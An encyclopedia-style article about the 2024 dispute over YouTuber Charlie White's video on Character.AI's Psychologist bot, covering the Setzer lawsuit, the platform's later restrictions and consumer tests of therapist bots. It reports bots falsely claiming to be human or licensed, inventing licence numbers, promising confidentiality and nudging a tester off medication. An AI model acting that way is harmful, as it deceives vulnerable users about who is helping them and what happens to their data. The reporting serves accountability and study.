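# Character.AI users' backlash against Charlie White (penguinz0) and his reply

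## White's first video and the events behind it

In autumn 2024 the American YouTuber Charlie White published a video about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who had died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a website and app where people chat with AI characters. White tried one of the site's bots, called Psychologist, and presented the conversation as a warning. The video drew objections, which he answered in a second video. The dispute concerns whether coverage like White's led to restrictions for everyone who used the site, and whether a bot that claims to be a human psychologist is deceiving anybody or only playing its part.

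White, who also goes by MoistCr1TiKaL and penguinz0, had 18.2 million YouTube subscribers as of July 2026. He uploads daily, in a deadpan comic style, on gaming, politics and much else, according to PetaPixel's *YouTuber Cr1tikal Fools Viewers to Show How Good AI Video Has Become* (2025). Much of his commentary is about how online platforms treat their users, so a lawsuit against a chatbot company was a typical subject for him.

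### How Character.AI worked in 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. By October 2024 it had more than 20 million users, according to The New York Times' *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024), the column that brought Setzer's death to wide attention. Americans could join at 13 and Europeans at 16. The site had no parental controls and no safety features specific to minors. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said the average user spent more than an hour a day on the platform.

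Users create most of the characters on Character.AI. Lee and Joseph, in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, identify the site's combination of generative AI and content that users make for one another as its distinctive feature. To make a character, a user fills in a short form, which the complaint in the lawsuit over Setzer's death, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes field by field. The creator enters a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting that opens each chat. The form also has a field for a longer "definition", which usually consists of sample dialogue. The creator then chooses whether the character is public, private or open only to people who have the link.

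After that, the company's language model generates all of the character's messages except the greeting, which the creator writes. Creators cannot read other people's conversations with their characters or be sure that the model will follow their instructions. Garcia's lawyers allege that a character can act sexually toward users despite explicit instructions not to. So when a bot insists in mid-conversation that it is a psychologist, the company's model is generating that claim from a premise a user wrote.

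Most of the site's heaviest traffic was unrelated to therapy. The company said many users came for role-play, in which user and bot both speak as characters in a story, according to *Teens are reaching out to AI therapy bots at Character.ai* (Ragni, 2024). The top character in January 2024 was Raiden Shogun, from a video game, with 282 million messages.

In October 2024, each chat carried the disclaimer "Reminder: everything Characters say is made up!", quoted in full in Blavity's *Daenerys Targaryen AI Chatbot Blamed For 14-Year-Old's Death By Suicide* (2024). The disclaimer described the content of the replies but did not specify who or what was producing them. It therefore did not contradict a popular conspiracy theory among users that real people were secretly typing the bots' lines, which Lucas (2024) reported in *The teens making friends with AI chatbots* after interviewing teenage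 users for The Verge. The replacement that the company announced that month began "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person" and told users to treat the bot's words as fiction and not to rely on them as fact or advice.

### The Psychologist bot

Sam Zaia, a New Zealander, built Psychologist for his own use and was surprised by its popularity. By mid-January 2024 it had received 78 million messages in a year, 18 million of them since November, Ragni reported. The site then had 475 bots offering this kind of support in various languages. Of the others for which Ragni gives figures, "Are you feeling OK?" had 16.5 million messages and "Therapist" had 12 million. By May, Psychologist had passed 95 million. These figures count messages, and the company did not disclose how many people used any one bot.

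Lucas, who identifies the bot's creator only by the handle @Blazeman98, describes a profile picture of a woman on the end of a couch with a clipboard, and a description that reads "Someone who helps with life difficulties." The bot always greeted users with "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?" It then often tried to lead them through cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy for changing how a person thinks about their problems.

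Some users said Psychologist had helped them. A 15-year-old in Alberta, whom Lucas calls Aaron, turned to it after falling out with his friends, and told her that healing "would have been so hard" without Character.AI. He also thought he might be a little addicted to the site. In The Verge's test conversations, the bot claimed to have inferred emotions or mental health problems from one-line exchanges, suggested diagnoses including depression and bipolar disorder, and at one point raised the possibility of childhood abuse. According to Ragni, Theresa Plewman, a psychotherapist who spoke to the BBC about the bot, also criticized its hasty assumptions but acknowledged that an immediate reply could help a person in crisis.

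### Sewell Setzer III and his mother's lawsuit

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14, according to *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* He talked to several characters, most of them from *Game of Thrones*, and grew closest to a user-made version of Daenerys Targaryen that he called Dany. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual. In others, The New York Times reported, the bot acted as a friend who listened without judging. Over the same months he withdrew from people, lost interest in things he had enjoyed and began getting into trouble at school. In late 2023 his parents arranged for him to see a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, according to the complaint, did not know about the chatbots.

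Setzer told the Daenerys bot that he was having thoughts of suicide. The New York Times printed a passage in which the bot told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. But Garcia alleges in her complaint that the bot kept returning to the subject and that one of its replies amounted to encouragement. At the time, the site did not yet have the pop-up that later directed some users to a suicide prevention hotline. Setzer died on February 28, 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the bot.

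Accounts conflict on whether he thought Dany was a person, and the answer matters for White's argument. The New York Times, drawing on his journal, his chat logs, court filings and his mother's recollections, reported that he knew no human was typing back. Garcia alleges in her complaint that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand that the bot was not real. She told CBS News, in *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, that her son had believed he could enter the bot's world by dying.

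These accounts are closer than they look. A person can know that software writes the messages and still become absorbed in the relationship. Setzer's journal, in which he wrote of detaching from "this 'reality'" and feeling more in love with Dany, seems to describe this. If the newspaper is right, he grew attached although he knew he was talking to a bot. That is a different danger from mistaking a bot for a human being, and a clearer disclaimer might do little to prevent it.

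On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, Google and Google's parent company Alphabet in federal court in Florida. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The central allegation in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* is that the defendants knowingly aimed a dangerous product at children and programmed it to "misrepresent itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". White later tried out the psychotherapist role.

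The complaint's long description of how characters work also had a legal purpose. Section 230, an American law, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Garcia's lawyers argued that it should not apply because a bot's replies are the company's own output, no matter who filled in the character's form.

Character.AI called the death tragic and said it took users' safety very seriously. Ruoti told CBS News that Setzer had written the most sexually graphic replies himself, using the site's editing feature. The New York Times found that most of the messages Setzer received showed no sign of editing, and its reporter recreated many similar conversations on his own account, including some about depression and self-harm. Google said it had played no part in developing Character.AI. On October 23, the day the column appeared, Character.AI published a list of safety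 measures, some already in place and others still to come, according to Know Your Meme's *Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

The suit survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press's litigation tracker entry *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The suit never produced a verdict, so the claim that the product's design caused Setzer's death remains an allegation.

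### What White did in the video

Margarida Bastos describes White's first video in *Did a ‘Game of Thrones’ AI chatbot cause the death*, a We Got This Covered article about the Setzer case. She writes that White wanted to raise awareness of the dangers of AI built for companionship, and that he illustrated his view with his conversation with the Psychologist bot. Bastos calls the conversation "worrisome" and thinks it illustrates how severely the company's AI can blur the line between real life and fiction. She does not give the video's title, date or viewing figures, or quote White's questions or the bot's answers.

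However, other people asked the same bot similar questions, and their results give a fair idea of what White probably encountered. When The Verge asked about its existence, months before the lawsuit, the bot replied, "Yes, I'm definitely a real person", and promised that none of it was imaginary or a dream, Lucas reported. Laurie Segall, who runs the media company Mostly Human Media, told CBS News that in her team's tests the psychologist bot would often describe itself as a trained medical professional. Her team also asked a bot whether it was human, and it answered that it was a human sitting behind a screen. In the complaint, Garcia's lawyers allege that many if not most of the site's characters insist they are real people when asked.

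Of the three reports, The Verge's conversation deserves the most weight because it took place before the lawsuit. The lawyers were arguing a case, and Segall was interviewing Garcia for a new YouTube show as part of a media tour timed to the filing of the suit, so her tests were not fully independent of it. White's later remarks are consistent with these reports. In the follow-up video, he objected to bots that try to convince users that they are human and that the help they offer is professional.

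If his conversation did go that way, it showed that Psychologist, one of the site's most popular characters and open to anyone of 13 or over in the United States, would hold to a false claim about itself when a user asked in earnest. That is serious however the Setzer case is read. A *Game of Thrones* fan has plenty of reminders that Daenerys Targaryen is fictional, but many real psychologists work online, and a person who opens a chat with one may well be looking for help. One conversation cannot show how often a bot behaves this way, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one chat to the next. Nor can a sceptical adult's chat with Psychologist show what happened to Setzer, a 14-year-old who spent ten months talking to a different character.

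White seems to have expected little argument about this. In response to objections, he made a second video titled "I Didn't Think This Would be Controversial."

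## Did the coverage bring on the new restrictions?

The case against coverage like White's is roughly that it led to restrictions on adults who had done nothing wrong. Suppose an adult pays for a subscription and has spent months writing a story with one character, perhaps one she built herself, without breaking the site's rules. Then a newspaper and some YouTubers publicise the death of a 14-year-old, and within days her character and her chats with it are gone, and the remaining characters are duller. On this view, the company could have protected children without touching her account.

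### What users said in October 2024

VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (October 23, 2024) quotes two angry Reddit posts. Dqixy complained that the site now banned every theme unsuitable for children and that the characters felt "soulless". Another user, visions_of_gideon_, had lost every chat with a Targaryen theme, including months of conversation with some bots. This user paid for c.ai+, the $9.99-a-month subscription, insisted that the chats contained "Nothing inappropriate", and was ready to quit. Similar complaints filled the feedback channel on the site's Discord server. The Reddit posts came from screenshots that an AI commentator had shared on X, so they show how angry some users were but not how many felt that way.

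The company confirmed the losses in its safety announcement, which said that it had recently removed a group of characters "flagged as violative" and that users would lose their chat histories with them. Dqixy's claim that the site was never really meant for kids is weaker, since Character.AI accepted Americans from the age of 13. VentureBeat cites an estimate that more than half of users were between 18 and 24, but the estimate has no category for anyone younger. Some users wanted the company to build a separate, stricter product for under-18s and leave the main site freer for adults. The proposal was reasonable, and the company later moved some way towards it.

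Neither of the two quoted users mentions White, and both are angry at the company. No dated post blaming him by name has been found, so the claim to test is the broader one that publicity about Setzer's death, including White's video, caused the restrictions.

### The order of events

Sources disagree about when Character.AI announced its safety measures. VentureBeat and Know Your Meme date the announcement to October 23, and Know Your Meme places it a few hours after The New York Times column. Battison (2024), in *Mother says teenage son took his own life after 'falling in love'*, dates it to October 22, as does SquidHat's *Feed The Machine* (2024), a hostile dossier on the company by an anonymous group of activists, educators and users.

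October 22 is very probably the correct date for the announcement. The company put the measures on its blog and then linked to them from a message of condolence on X on the morning of October 23, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Anyone who found the announcement through X would naturally have given it the later date. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024), a summary of the blog post, is timestamped 5:30 that morning, more than two hours before the X message, although the two timestamps may be in different time zones.

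The deletions came early too. Know Your Meme reproduces an X post from the evening of October 22 showing blank search results for "all the Targaryen bots".

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 22 | Megan Garcia files her lawsuit |
| October 22 | Character.AI publishes its safety measures on its blog |
| October 22, 8:58 PM | A user reports on X that the Targaryen bots have gone |
| October 23 | The New York Times publishes its column on Setzer's death |
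| October 23, 7:48 AM | Character.AI posts its condolences on X, with a link to the measures |
| Probably October 23 or later | White publishes his first video |

The last row is an inference, because We Got This Covered does not date the video. But White was commenting on a case that was filed on October 22 and became widely known a day later. Even if he had uploaded the video on October 22, the company would have had only hours to watch it, draft a policy and choose which bots to delete.

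White's video almost certainly did not cause the loss of the Targaryen bots or the measures announced alongside it: changes to the model for minors, better detection of rule-breaking messages, a revised disclaimer and a notice after an hour on the site.

The dates leave open the possibility that some press coverage prompted the restrictions. The New York Times column included remarks from the company's head of trust and safety, so the company must have known a story was coming and may have wanted to act first. It also faced a wrongful death suit. The blog post did not mention Setzer, and the available evidence cannot separate the two motives. SquidHat attributed the site-wide changes to the lawsuit. The company said it had been investing in safety for six months and had hired heads of trust and safety and of content policy. If that is true, some tightening was under way before the public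 had heard of the case, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

Even if publicity did push Character.AI to act, the company decided how. It could have hidden the Targaryen bots from search and let people keep their old conversations. Instead it also cut off the chat histories, which was much of what visions_of_gideon_ was angry about. A defender of the users might answer that anyone who publicises a lawsuit over a child's death should expect the company to overreact. That may be so, but the same argument would count against Garcia's decision to sue, since it implies that a mother should keep quiet about her son's death so that other people can continue their stories.

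### Complaints about the filter are older

The users quoted in October complained about deleted bots and blander replies. The complaint about replies has a long history. Character.AI added its filter against sexual content shortly after launch, according to the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, and many users have blamed the filter for incoherent or repetitive conversation.

According to SquidHat, the filter uses a second model to check each reply as the bot generates it. If that model detects banned content, generation stops and the reply disappears from the user's log. The company also scans a character's definition when the creator publishes it, and rescans existing characters from time to time. A character that fails is hidden from everyone except its creator, sometimes after a year without trouble. The dossier dates changes made after October 22, but this description is undated, so the practice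 appears to be older. If so, popular bots could vanish from public view without any scandal.

According to the dossier, users had campaigned for years for a switch to turn the filter off, and the thread requesting it was the most upvoted in the community's history before it vanished. No independent source has confirmed this. The dossier also accuses the company of serving sexual content to children because the filter worked so badly. Some of the site's most committed critics, then, thought it was too strict with adults and too lax with minors, and saw no conflict between the two complaints.

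Better evidence comes from 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, about users who thought their bots' personalities had suddenly changed. The article is undated, but one user places the change "around June 22" and describes it as only days old. Other details, including a reference to the company's 2023 funding round as "last year", date the article to late June 2024 or very soon after, about four months before Garcia sued.

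The complaints in 404 Media's article closely resemble those from October. A 28-year-old woman who talked to several versions of Astarion, a character from the game *Baldur's Gate*, found that they had become interchangeable. They got stuck in loops and forgot everything but the last message or two. Another user's bot, based on a fighter from *Street Fighter*, refused to fight. This user did not want sexual content but still kept running into the filter. A company spokesperson told 404 Media that it had made no major changes, but that some users might have been included in a test of new features.

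Users notice when replies get worse, but they cannot tell from the replies whether the cause is a stricter filter, a different model or a temporary experiment. This makes it hard to blame the coverage for the bland replies in October, though Dqixy may well have been right that the bots had changed. The deletion of the Targaryen bots was different because it was sudden and visible, and it happened on the day of the lawsuit.

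Such resentment also extends beyond one site. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people describing their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI companions. Over time, the posts shifted from happy accounts of intimacy towards technical problems, how platforms were run and real-world consequences. The sample leaves out people who only write adventure stories, and the study does not test what caused the shift. Still, it suggests that people who become attached to a bot end up arguing with the company that controls it, whether or not a YouTuber is involved.

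### The restrictions that followed

White's videos could still have added to the pressure for later changes. In December 2024, Character.AI made the next large change by introducing a separate model for users under 18. The company said it had developed the model over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It wanted to steer the model away from certain responses and make "sensitive or suggestive content" less likely, the company said. The October announcement had promised changes to the models for minors in almost the same words, so the plan predated White's video, though the video might have made the company move faster.

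By then the company was also facing a second lawsuit, which alleged, among other things, that a bot had hinted to a child that killing his parents was acceptable. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company added parental controls and had recently begun purging content. Such a lawsuit is a more obvious reason to act quickly than a critical video.

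White's own complaint was also narrower than the restrictions. He objected to bots that pass themselves off as human, and in the passage that We Got This Covered quotes from his follow-up video, he does not ask for tamer stories or for the removal of fictional characters. The October measure closest to his concern was the revised disclaimer, which affected adult storytellers very little.

The broader complaint, that publicity in general brought on restrictions, is better supported. Shortly after Garcia sued, the news site Futurism found many bots on Character.AI devoted to suicide. One responded as if offended when a reporter wanted to seek human help, and discouraged the reporter from contacting a hotline. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) looks back on that work and calls the company's approach "deeply reactive". If she is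 right, outside attention prompted much of its moderation. But it is hard to argue that reporters should have ignored those bots to protect other users' stories.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from chatting with its characters. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reports that the decision came amid mounting lawsuits and regulatory pressure. According to The Record, regulators had been asking what teenagers might encounter in chats and how open-ended conversation with AI might affect them. The ban took effect on November 25, about a year after White's videos. The company enforced it using its own age-estimation methods and tools from an outside firm, Persona.

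Adults who had asked for a separate system for minors now had something close to it. But separating adults from minors requires age checks, and by spring 2026 users were complaining about those too. 404 Media's *Lobotomized* describes hundreds of hostile posts and several Reddit communities that users had set up to resist the changes or look for alternatives. Users objected to "invasive age verification", new filters, advertisements, usage limits and the removal of models they liked. The replacement model, PipSqueak 2, drew about 1,000 comments in the company's own feedback thread, almost all negative. 404 Media blames both regulation and the high cost of running AI. Cost is the more likely explanation for the advertisements and usage limits, and Character.AI would have faced those costs even if nobody had reported on Setzer.

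Legal pressure continued after Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. By July, hundreds of people who blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency had contacted Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful death cases against generative AI companies, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). Publicity presumably helped some of them find her. If White contributed to later restrictions, it was most plausibly in a similar way. His video had a large audience and could have prompted a parent to look at a child's phone and then call a lawyer or a regulator, though there is no evidence that anyone did so because of him.

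On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In its announcement, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), the company described "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and a plan to sell the business. CBS News gave a similar account in its headline, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

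According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the court papers describe AI entertainment as "costly to develop and grow". They say that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", helped leave the company without enough cash to continue in its present form. The company listed costs first but did not say how much each factor contributed. Lawsuits and regulators clearly hurt it, but it is uncertain whether it could have paid for its users' conversations without them, since it had no revenue in March 2023, when investors valued it at more than a billion dollars.

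## Was the bot only playing its role? The objection and White's reply

White complained that the Psychologist bot passed itself off as a human professional. Some of the bot's defenders would agree that it did but see nothing wrong with that, because it was playing a psychologist and psychologists are human.

No post has come to light in which a user puts this to White directly, so it is best treated as an argument that belongs to nobody in particular. In full it runs like this:

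1. People come to Character.AI to talk to fictional characters, and they pick the character themselves.
2. The company's model has instructions to stay in that character.
3. A psychologist in a story who is asked whether she is human will say yes.
4. Every chat carries a disclaimer that the characters' words are made up.
5. White therefore filmed the product working as designed.

Much of the objection is true. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh guide for families, presents staying in character as an ordinary part of how the service works. According to The Decoder, the Psychologist bot's greeting also always began with a disclaimer about its answers.

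### How a definition becomes a claim to be human

In an invented example, a user creates a character called Dr. Mara Ellis and defines her as a clinical psychologist with twenty years' experience and an office. He adds a sample line in which she asks a client to take a seat. A stranger opens a chat with Mara and types, "Are you a real person?" The model receives the creator's text and the conversation so far, and it writes a continuation that fits them. "Of course I am, I've been doing this for twenty years" fits much better than "No, I'm a language model," which has no basis in the text. If the creator had described Mara as a computer program that knows a lot about psychology, the same model would probably have answered no.

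The creator in this example gave Mara a job that only humans hold, and the model supplied the other human details. He never told it to lie, or even said that Mara was human. If the stranger asked for more details, the model might well name the university where she trained.

Research on the site supports this account. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) describes the text a creator types into the character form as prompts that guide the model in playing the persona. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the model follows such text. The researchers made 40 copies of one character, put the line "I'm 21 years old" into one of four fields in each copy, and asked every copy its age. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one refused to answer. The team then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different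 fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and copies with more ages were more likely to give an age that was in none of the fields.

Age is a less loaded subject than being human, and the experiment does not show what Psychologist would do. But it suggests that bots on the site take facts about themselves from what their creators typed, and sometimes make them up. User-made bots on Instagram, which run on Meta's AI, have also made up facts about themselves. When a reporter asked a therapist bot there whether it was licensed, it replied that it was "a licensed psychologist with extensive training", according to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*. Such bots also invented licence numbers when the reporter pushed for credentials.

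So the objection is right about the mechanism, but "working as designed" is a more awkward defence because it depends on whose design is meant. Sam Zaia, the psychology student who built Psychologist, shaped its replies with principles from his degree. He says in *Could a chatbot be your therapist?* that he never intended other people to use it as a tool, and he does not seem to have set out to convince strangers of anything. The company ran the model, opened the character to the public and decided what should happen when users sincerely asked who they were talking to. If the bot's answer was the intended result, that is a reason to criticise the company's design, as White did.

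### Why users want bots to stay in character

Any exception to staying in character would interrupt some role-play unnecessarily. A user acting out a kidnapping with a mafia boss, for example, does not need the character to stop and explain that he is software. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 character profiles and 2,078 Reddit posts, most of them by people who used the site. Among the most popular characters, 63% were written for some form of intimacy with the user, 39% included someone from an existing fictional world, and 8% included a member of the mafia or another crime group.

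The Reddit users in the study complained about interruptions, such as the filter cutting off a reply halfway or just as a scene reached its climax. They also disliked it when a bot turned romantic in a story that had nothing to do with romance, which one of them said "takes you out of the immersive experience". The *Baldur's Gate* fan who spoke to 404 Media had a similar complaint, because the particular character she had come for was no longer there.

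Role-play can also have serious uses. A clinician interviewed by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, hesitated to dismiss the technology because talking to a character might let a person practise social skills before a real conversation, but also warned that people can become so absorbed that they lose touch with reality, as with video games and live-action role-play. One Reddit user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues acted out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, explaining, "Because it is AI it is a safe environment". That is a good argument for role-play, but it weakens the defence of Psychologist, because this user felt safe knowing that no human was on the other end, whereas Psychologist claimed that there was one.

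Outsiders do misread play, though. Blake and colleagues studied what 4,172 people wrote on Character.AI's official Discord server and warn that researchers studying chatbot harms may mistake teenagers' trolling for distress. They also point to an analysis in which Anthropic's automated classifiers often labelled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful. White's viewers could have made a similar mistake. A bot's claim to be human looks like a lie to someone who has never used the site, but a regular user may read it as dialogue.

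The closest published version of the objection is Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* (2025), an essay about Setzer's case whose published excerpts do not discuss White. Its author sees the boy's exchanges with the Daenerys bot as fantasy role-play in which the bot, if anything, discouraged suicide, and compares the alarm over chatbots to earlier alarms over violent video games. But the author also concedes that the bot failed to warn anyone that a teenager was contemplating suicide, and that a lawyer might be able to argue negligence. This is a large concession, because a bot that never breaks character cannot get help for the user, however kind its replies are.

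### Where the fiction gives out

The weakest step in the objection is the first, that people who opened a chat with Psychologist were choosing fiction. Some surely were, but others wanted help with their own emotions and thought they had found it, even if they knew they were talking to software. *Could a chatbot be your therapist?* quotes a Reddit user who called the bot "a lifesaver." Another user said it had helped them and their boyfriend work out their emotions.

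Their way of using the site was not unusual either. Blake and colleagues sort young people's reasons for using Character.AI into three groups: regulating emotions, which they call restoration, experimenting creatively, and working out one's identity. Half of the highly engaged users they identified were between 13 and 17. A defence that relies on everyone understanding the genre has to work for an upset 13-year-old as well as for an adult who has written fan fiction for a decade.

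Creators' descriptions can make a bot's genre even less clear. Harrison Dupré recalls that the suicide-themed bots Futurism found were often advertised as skilled in "suicide prevention" and "mental health support". In conversation, these bots drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. A person who chose one for the advertised help had not agreed to that role-play.

The clearest example of the problem is a chat that the Consumer Federation of America (2025) printed in a complaint about mental health chatbots. A Character.AI therapist bot presented itself as a licensed counsellor with training in several therapies. When the user asked whether private information would stay confidential, the bot replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential", with an exception for subpoenas and other legal demands. The federation objected that the information could be used for any purpose,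 including marketing and training the company's models.

A fictional therapist can promise confidentiality to a fictional client without harming anyone, but a real user might type real secrets into a company's computers because of that promise. Even if the line is convincing in a story, it would still be a false statement about what happens to the user's data. False claims about credentials can mislead users in the same way. Pennsylvania has sued over a Character.AI bot that, state officials allege, claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake state licence number, according to CPTV.

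The model cannot reliably tell a role-player from a patient by text alone, so any rule for when it should drop character will sometimes be wrong. In an account carried by the AI Incident Database, a tester approached a popular bot called Therapist as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with her psychiatrist and her medication. She and her colleagues had made up this history, but a real patient could have typed the same words. A company therefore has to decide which mistake it would rather make. Interrupting a role-player is annoying, but assuring a patient that a licensed human is listening could affect whether she looks for one or what she does about her medication.

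This trade-off depends on the character. Making a vampire admit to being software would spoil most of the fun and protect hardly anyone. A psychologist character could admit it with less harm to the story, and the admission could matter much more to the user.

### What White said in reply

Only the title of White's second video and one passage, transcribed by We Got This Covered, are known. The article does not date the video. In the passage, White names no critics and tells them as a group, "You can toss tomatoes all you want". No live-stream statement about the dispute has been found either, so his case has to be judged on a few sentences.

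White calls it "dangerous and irresponsible" to have chatbots that do everything they can to pass for human. He objects equally to bots that persuade users they are getting "legitimate professional help or a legitimate emotional connection and relationship". He predicts that more people will become attached because they can no longer tell what is real while the bot is "fighting tooth and nail constantly" to make them believe in it.

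White does not dispute that the bot was in character. The objection explains why the bot claimed to be human, but his point is that a company should not offer the public a bot that does this, whatever the reason. An actor who plays a doctor is not lying to the audience. But if someone in the audience collapses and a neighbour shouts for a doctor, the actor should not answer in character. White can accept everything the objection says about role-play and still think that Character.AI needed a way for its bots to break character.

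On Psychologist, then, White's argument is stronger than his critics'. His language does make the bot sound more purposeful than it probably was. "Fighting tooth and nail" suggests a bot with a plan to deceive, but the model was more likely continuing a text about a psychologist. His own questions may also have prompted the denials, since a firm denial is a natural next line in a scene where a user keeps accusing a character of being fake. However, a person in distress might press the bot in the same way and would get the same denials.

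His argument is weaker when he moves from professional help to emotional connection, which covers far more of the site, including the romances that many users went there to write. It also leaves out adults who know that a character is software and want it to behave as if it were not. White doesn't say in the passage whether they should be free to choose that, perhaps through a setting they turn on themselves. Kieserman and colleagues warn that if a platform restricts its model's replies too heavily, users may move to less regulated platforms.

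White also treats attachment as the result of confusion, and says that more cases will "inevitably" follow. The link is plausible for some users, but people can become attached without being fooled, as Setzer may have done. Bhat's *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* reports a survey of 344 Character.AI users that found both a sense of growing relationships with characters and addictive use. An anonymous survey cannot establish whether bots' claims to be human caused the attachment or the addictive use. If they did not, making every character admit to being software would remove a real deception but leave much of the attachment in place.

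White's known remarks do not address the limits of a single test either. Larger tests have followed. In one, adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI bots through accounts registered to children, and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. That total depends on what the group counted as harmful and does not measure how often bots claim to be human, so it cannot show how typical White's conversation was. Other people's tests of therapist bots make it unlikely that his result was a fluke, which is enough for his main argument. If a popular bot claims to be a human professional to even a modest share of the people who sincerely ask, a company with millions of users has a serious problem.

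The passage also has no answer to the point about the disclaimer. A defender of the bot can say that White could see a notice the whole time that everything in the chat was made up, and that he chose to argue with the character instead of believing the notice.

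## Do disclaimers work when the bot says it is human?

A user who asked Psychologist whether it was human could see the character say yes while the company's notice on the same screen said otherwise. White assumes that many people will believe the character, while those who point to the disclaimer assume that people will believe the notice. Most of the evidence gathered since 2024 is about what bots write rather than what users believe, but some of it still casts doubt on the idea that a notice is enough to keep users from being misled.

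### A test of five therapist bots

In January 2026 two American consumer organisations, U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, published *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a test of five Character.AI bots. One researcher opened a free account, searched for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist", and picked the four most used general therapist characters and the most used psychiatrist. Each had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions. Psychologist, the bot White tried, was not among them. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each bot, always as the same invented psychiatric patient, who had recently switched from Lexapro to Prozac and was unhappy with the result.

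By then the site had two warnings. One, close in wording to the disclaimer the company announced in October 2024, stayed below the text box in every chat. The other appeared when a user opened a chat with a therapist or psychiatrist character, and began "This is not a real person or licensed professional". Only this second warning mentioned licences, and it disappeared once the user started messaging and could ask the bot whether it had one.

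One of the five bots claimed to be licensed. Before typing anything, users could also read in the public descriptions that one character was "a licensed therapist" and that the psychiatrist was trained to diagnose and treat mental health conditions. When the researcher asked whether the bots would share what they heard, all five said the conversation was confidential, and one added, "That's a promise," but the company's terms did not allow for confidentiality.

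An accurate description did not always stop a bot from claiming human experiences. One bot, which its creator had described as a "virtual therapist", told the researcher "I've been there too" and talked about being stuck on medication that didn't seem to fit.

### Two hours with Therapist

Ellen Hengesbach, one of the test's two authors, had already written about one chat in STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025). That chat is apparently the "Therapist 1" conversation in the later publication.

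When she first suggested stopping her medication, the bot asked about side effects and whether she had spoken to her doctor. Fifteen messages later she raised it again, and the bot praised her bravery. She then asked directly whether stopping was a good idea, and the bot warned her about withdrawal and recommended reducing the dose slowly under a doctor's guidance. But later it wrote out a schedule of dose cuts itself, and when she asked whether she was making the right decision, it answered "Yes." When she mentioned that her psychiatrist thought the drug was good for her, the bot replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

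The psychiatrist bot resisted longer but also eventually supported a taper, according to Hengesbach and Winters. They link the change to a weakness OpenAI has acknowledged in its own models, whose safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

The permanent warning was on the screen throughout Hengesbach's chat, but the bot's advice still got worse. The warning could only affect the reader. Hengesbach writes in STAT that she found it easy to remember the chat was fiction because her diagnosis and prescriptions were fiction too. She wonders whether a person with real symptoms would find it as easy, and calls it an open question whether the warnings would be enough.

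### How much five chats can show

The test shows that popular therapist bots were contradicting the company's warnings more than a year after White's videos. The confidentiality result is the strongest because all five bots made the same false promise. If each bot had only an even chance of making it in a given chat, all five would do so in about one of every 32 such tests. The promise was therefore probably common among the most used therapist characters at the time, but the test provides little evidence about obscure characters or the model that has since replaced the one the tested bots used.

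The medication advice is weaker evidence of how bots usually behave. Only two of the five bots produced a plan for coming off the drug, and the researcher deliberately kept returning to the subject. Hengesbach says her experience may not be representative. But her experience shows that such a conversation was possible on a site with both warnings, which is worrying enough when the bot has millions of interactions.

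Neither result shows what real users believed. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same bot, show the warning to only one group, and then ask everyone who or what they had been talking to and whether they would take its advice. Hengesbach and Winters did not attempt this. They were testing bots, and the only person in the study knew from the start that the bots weren't human.

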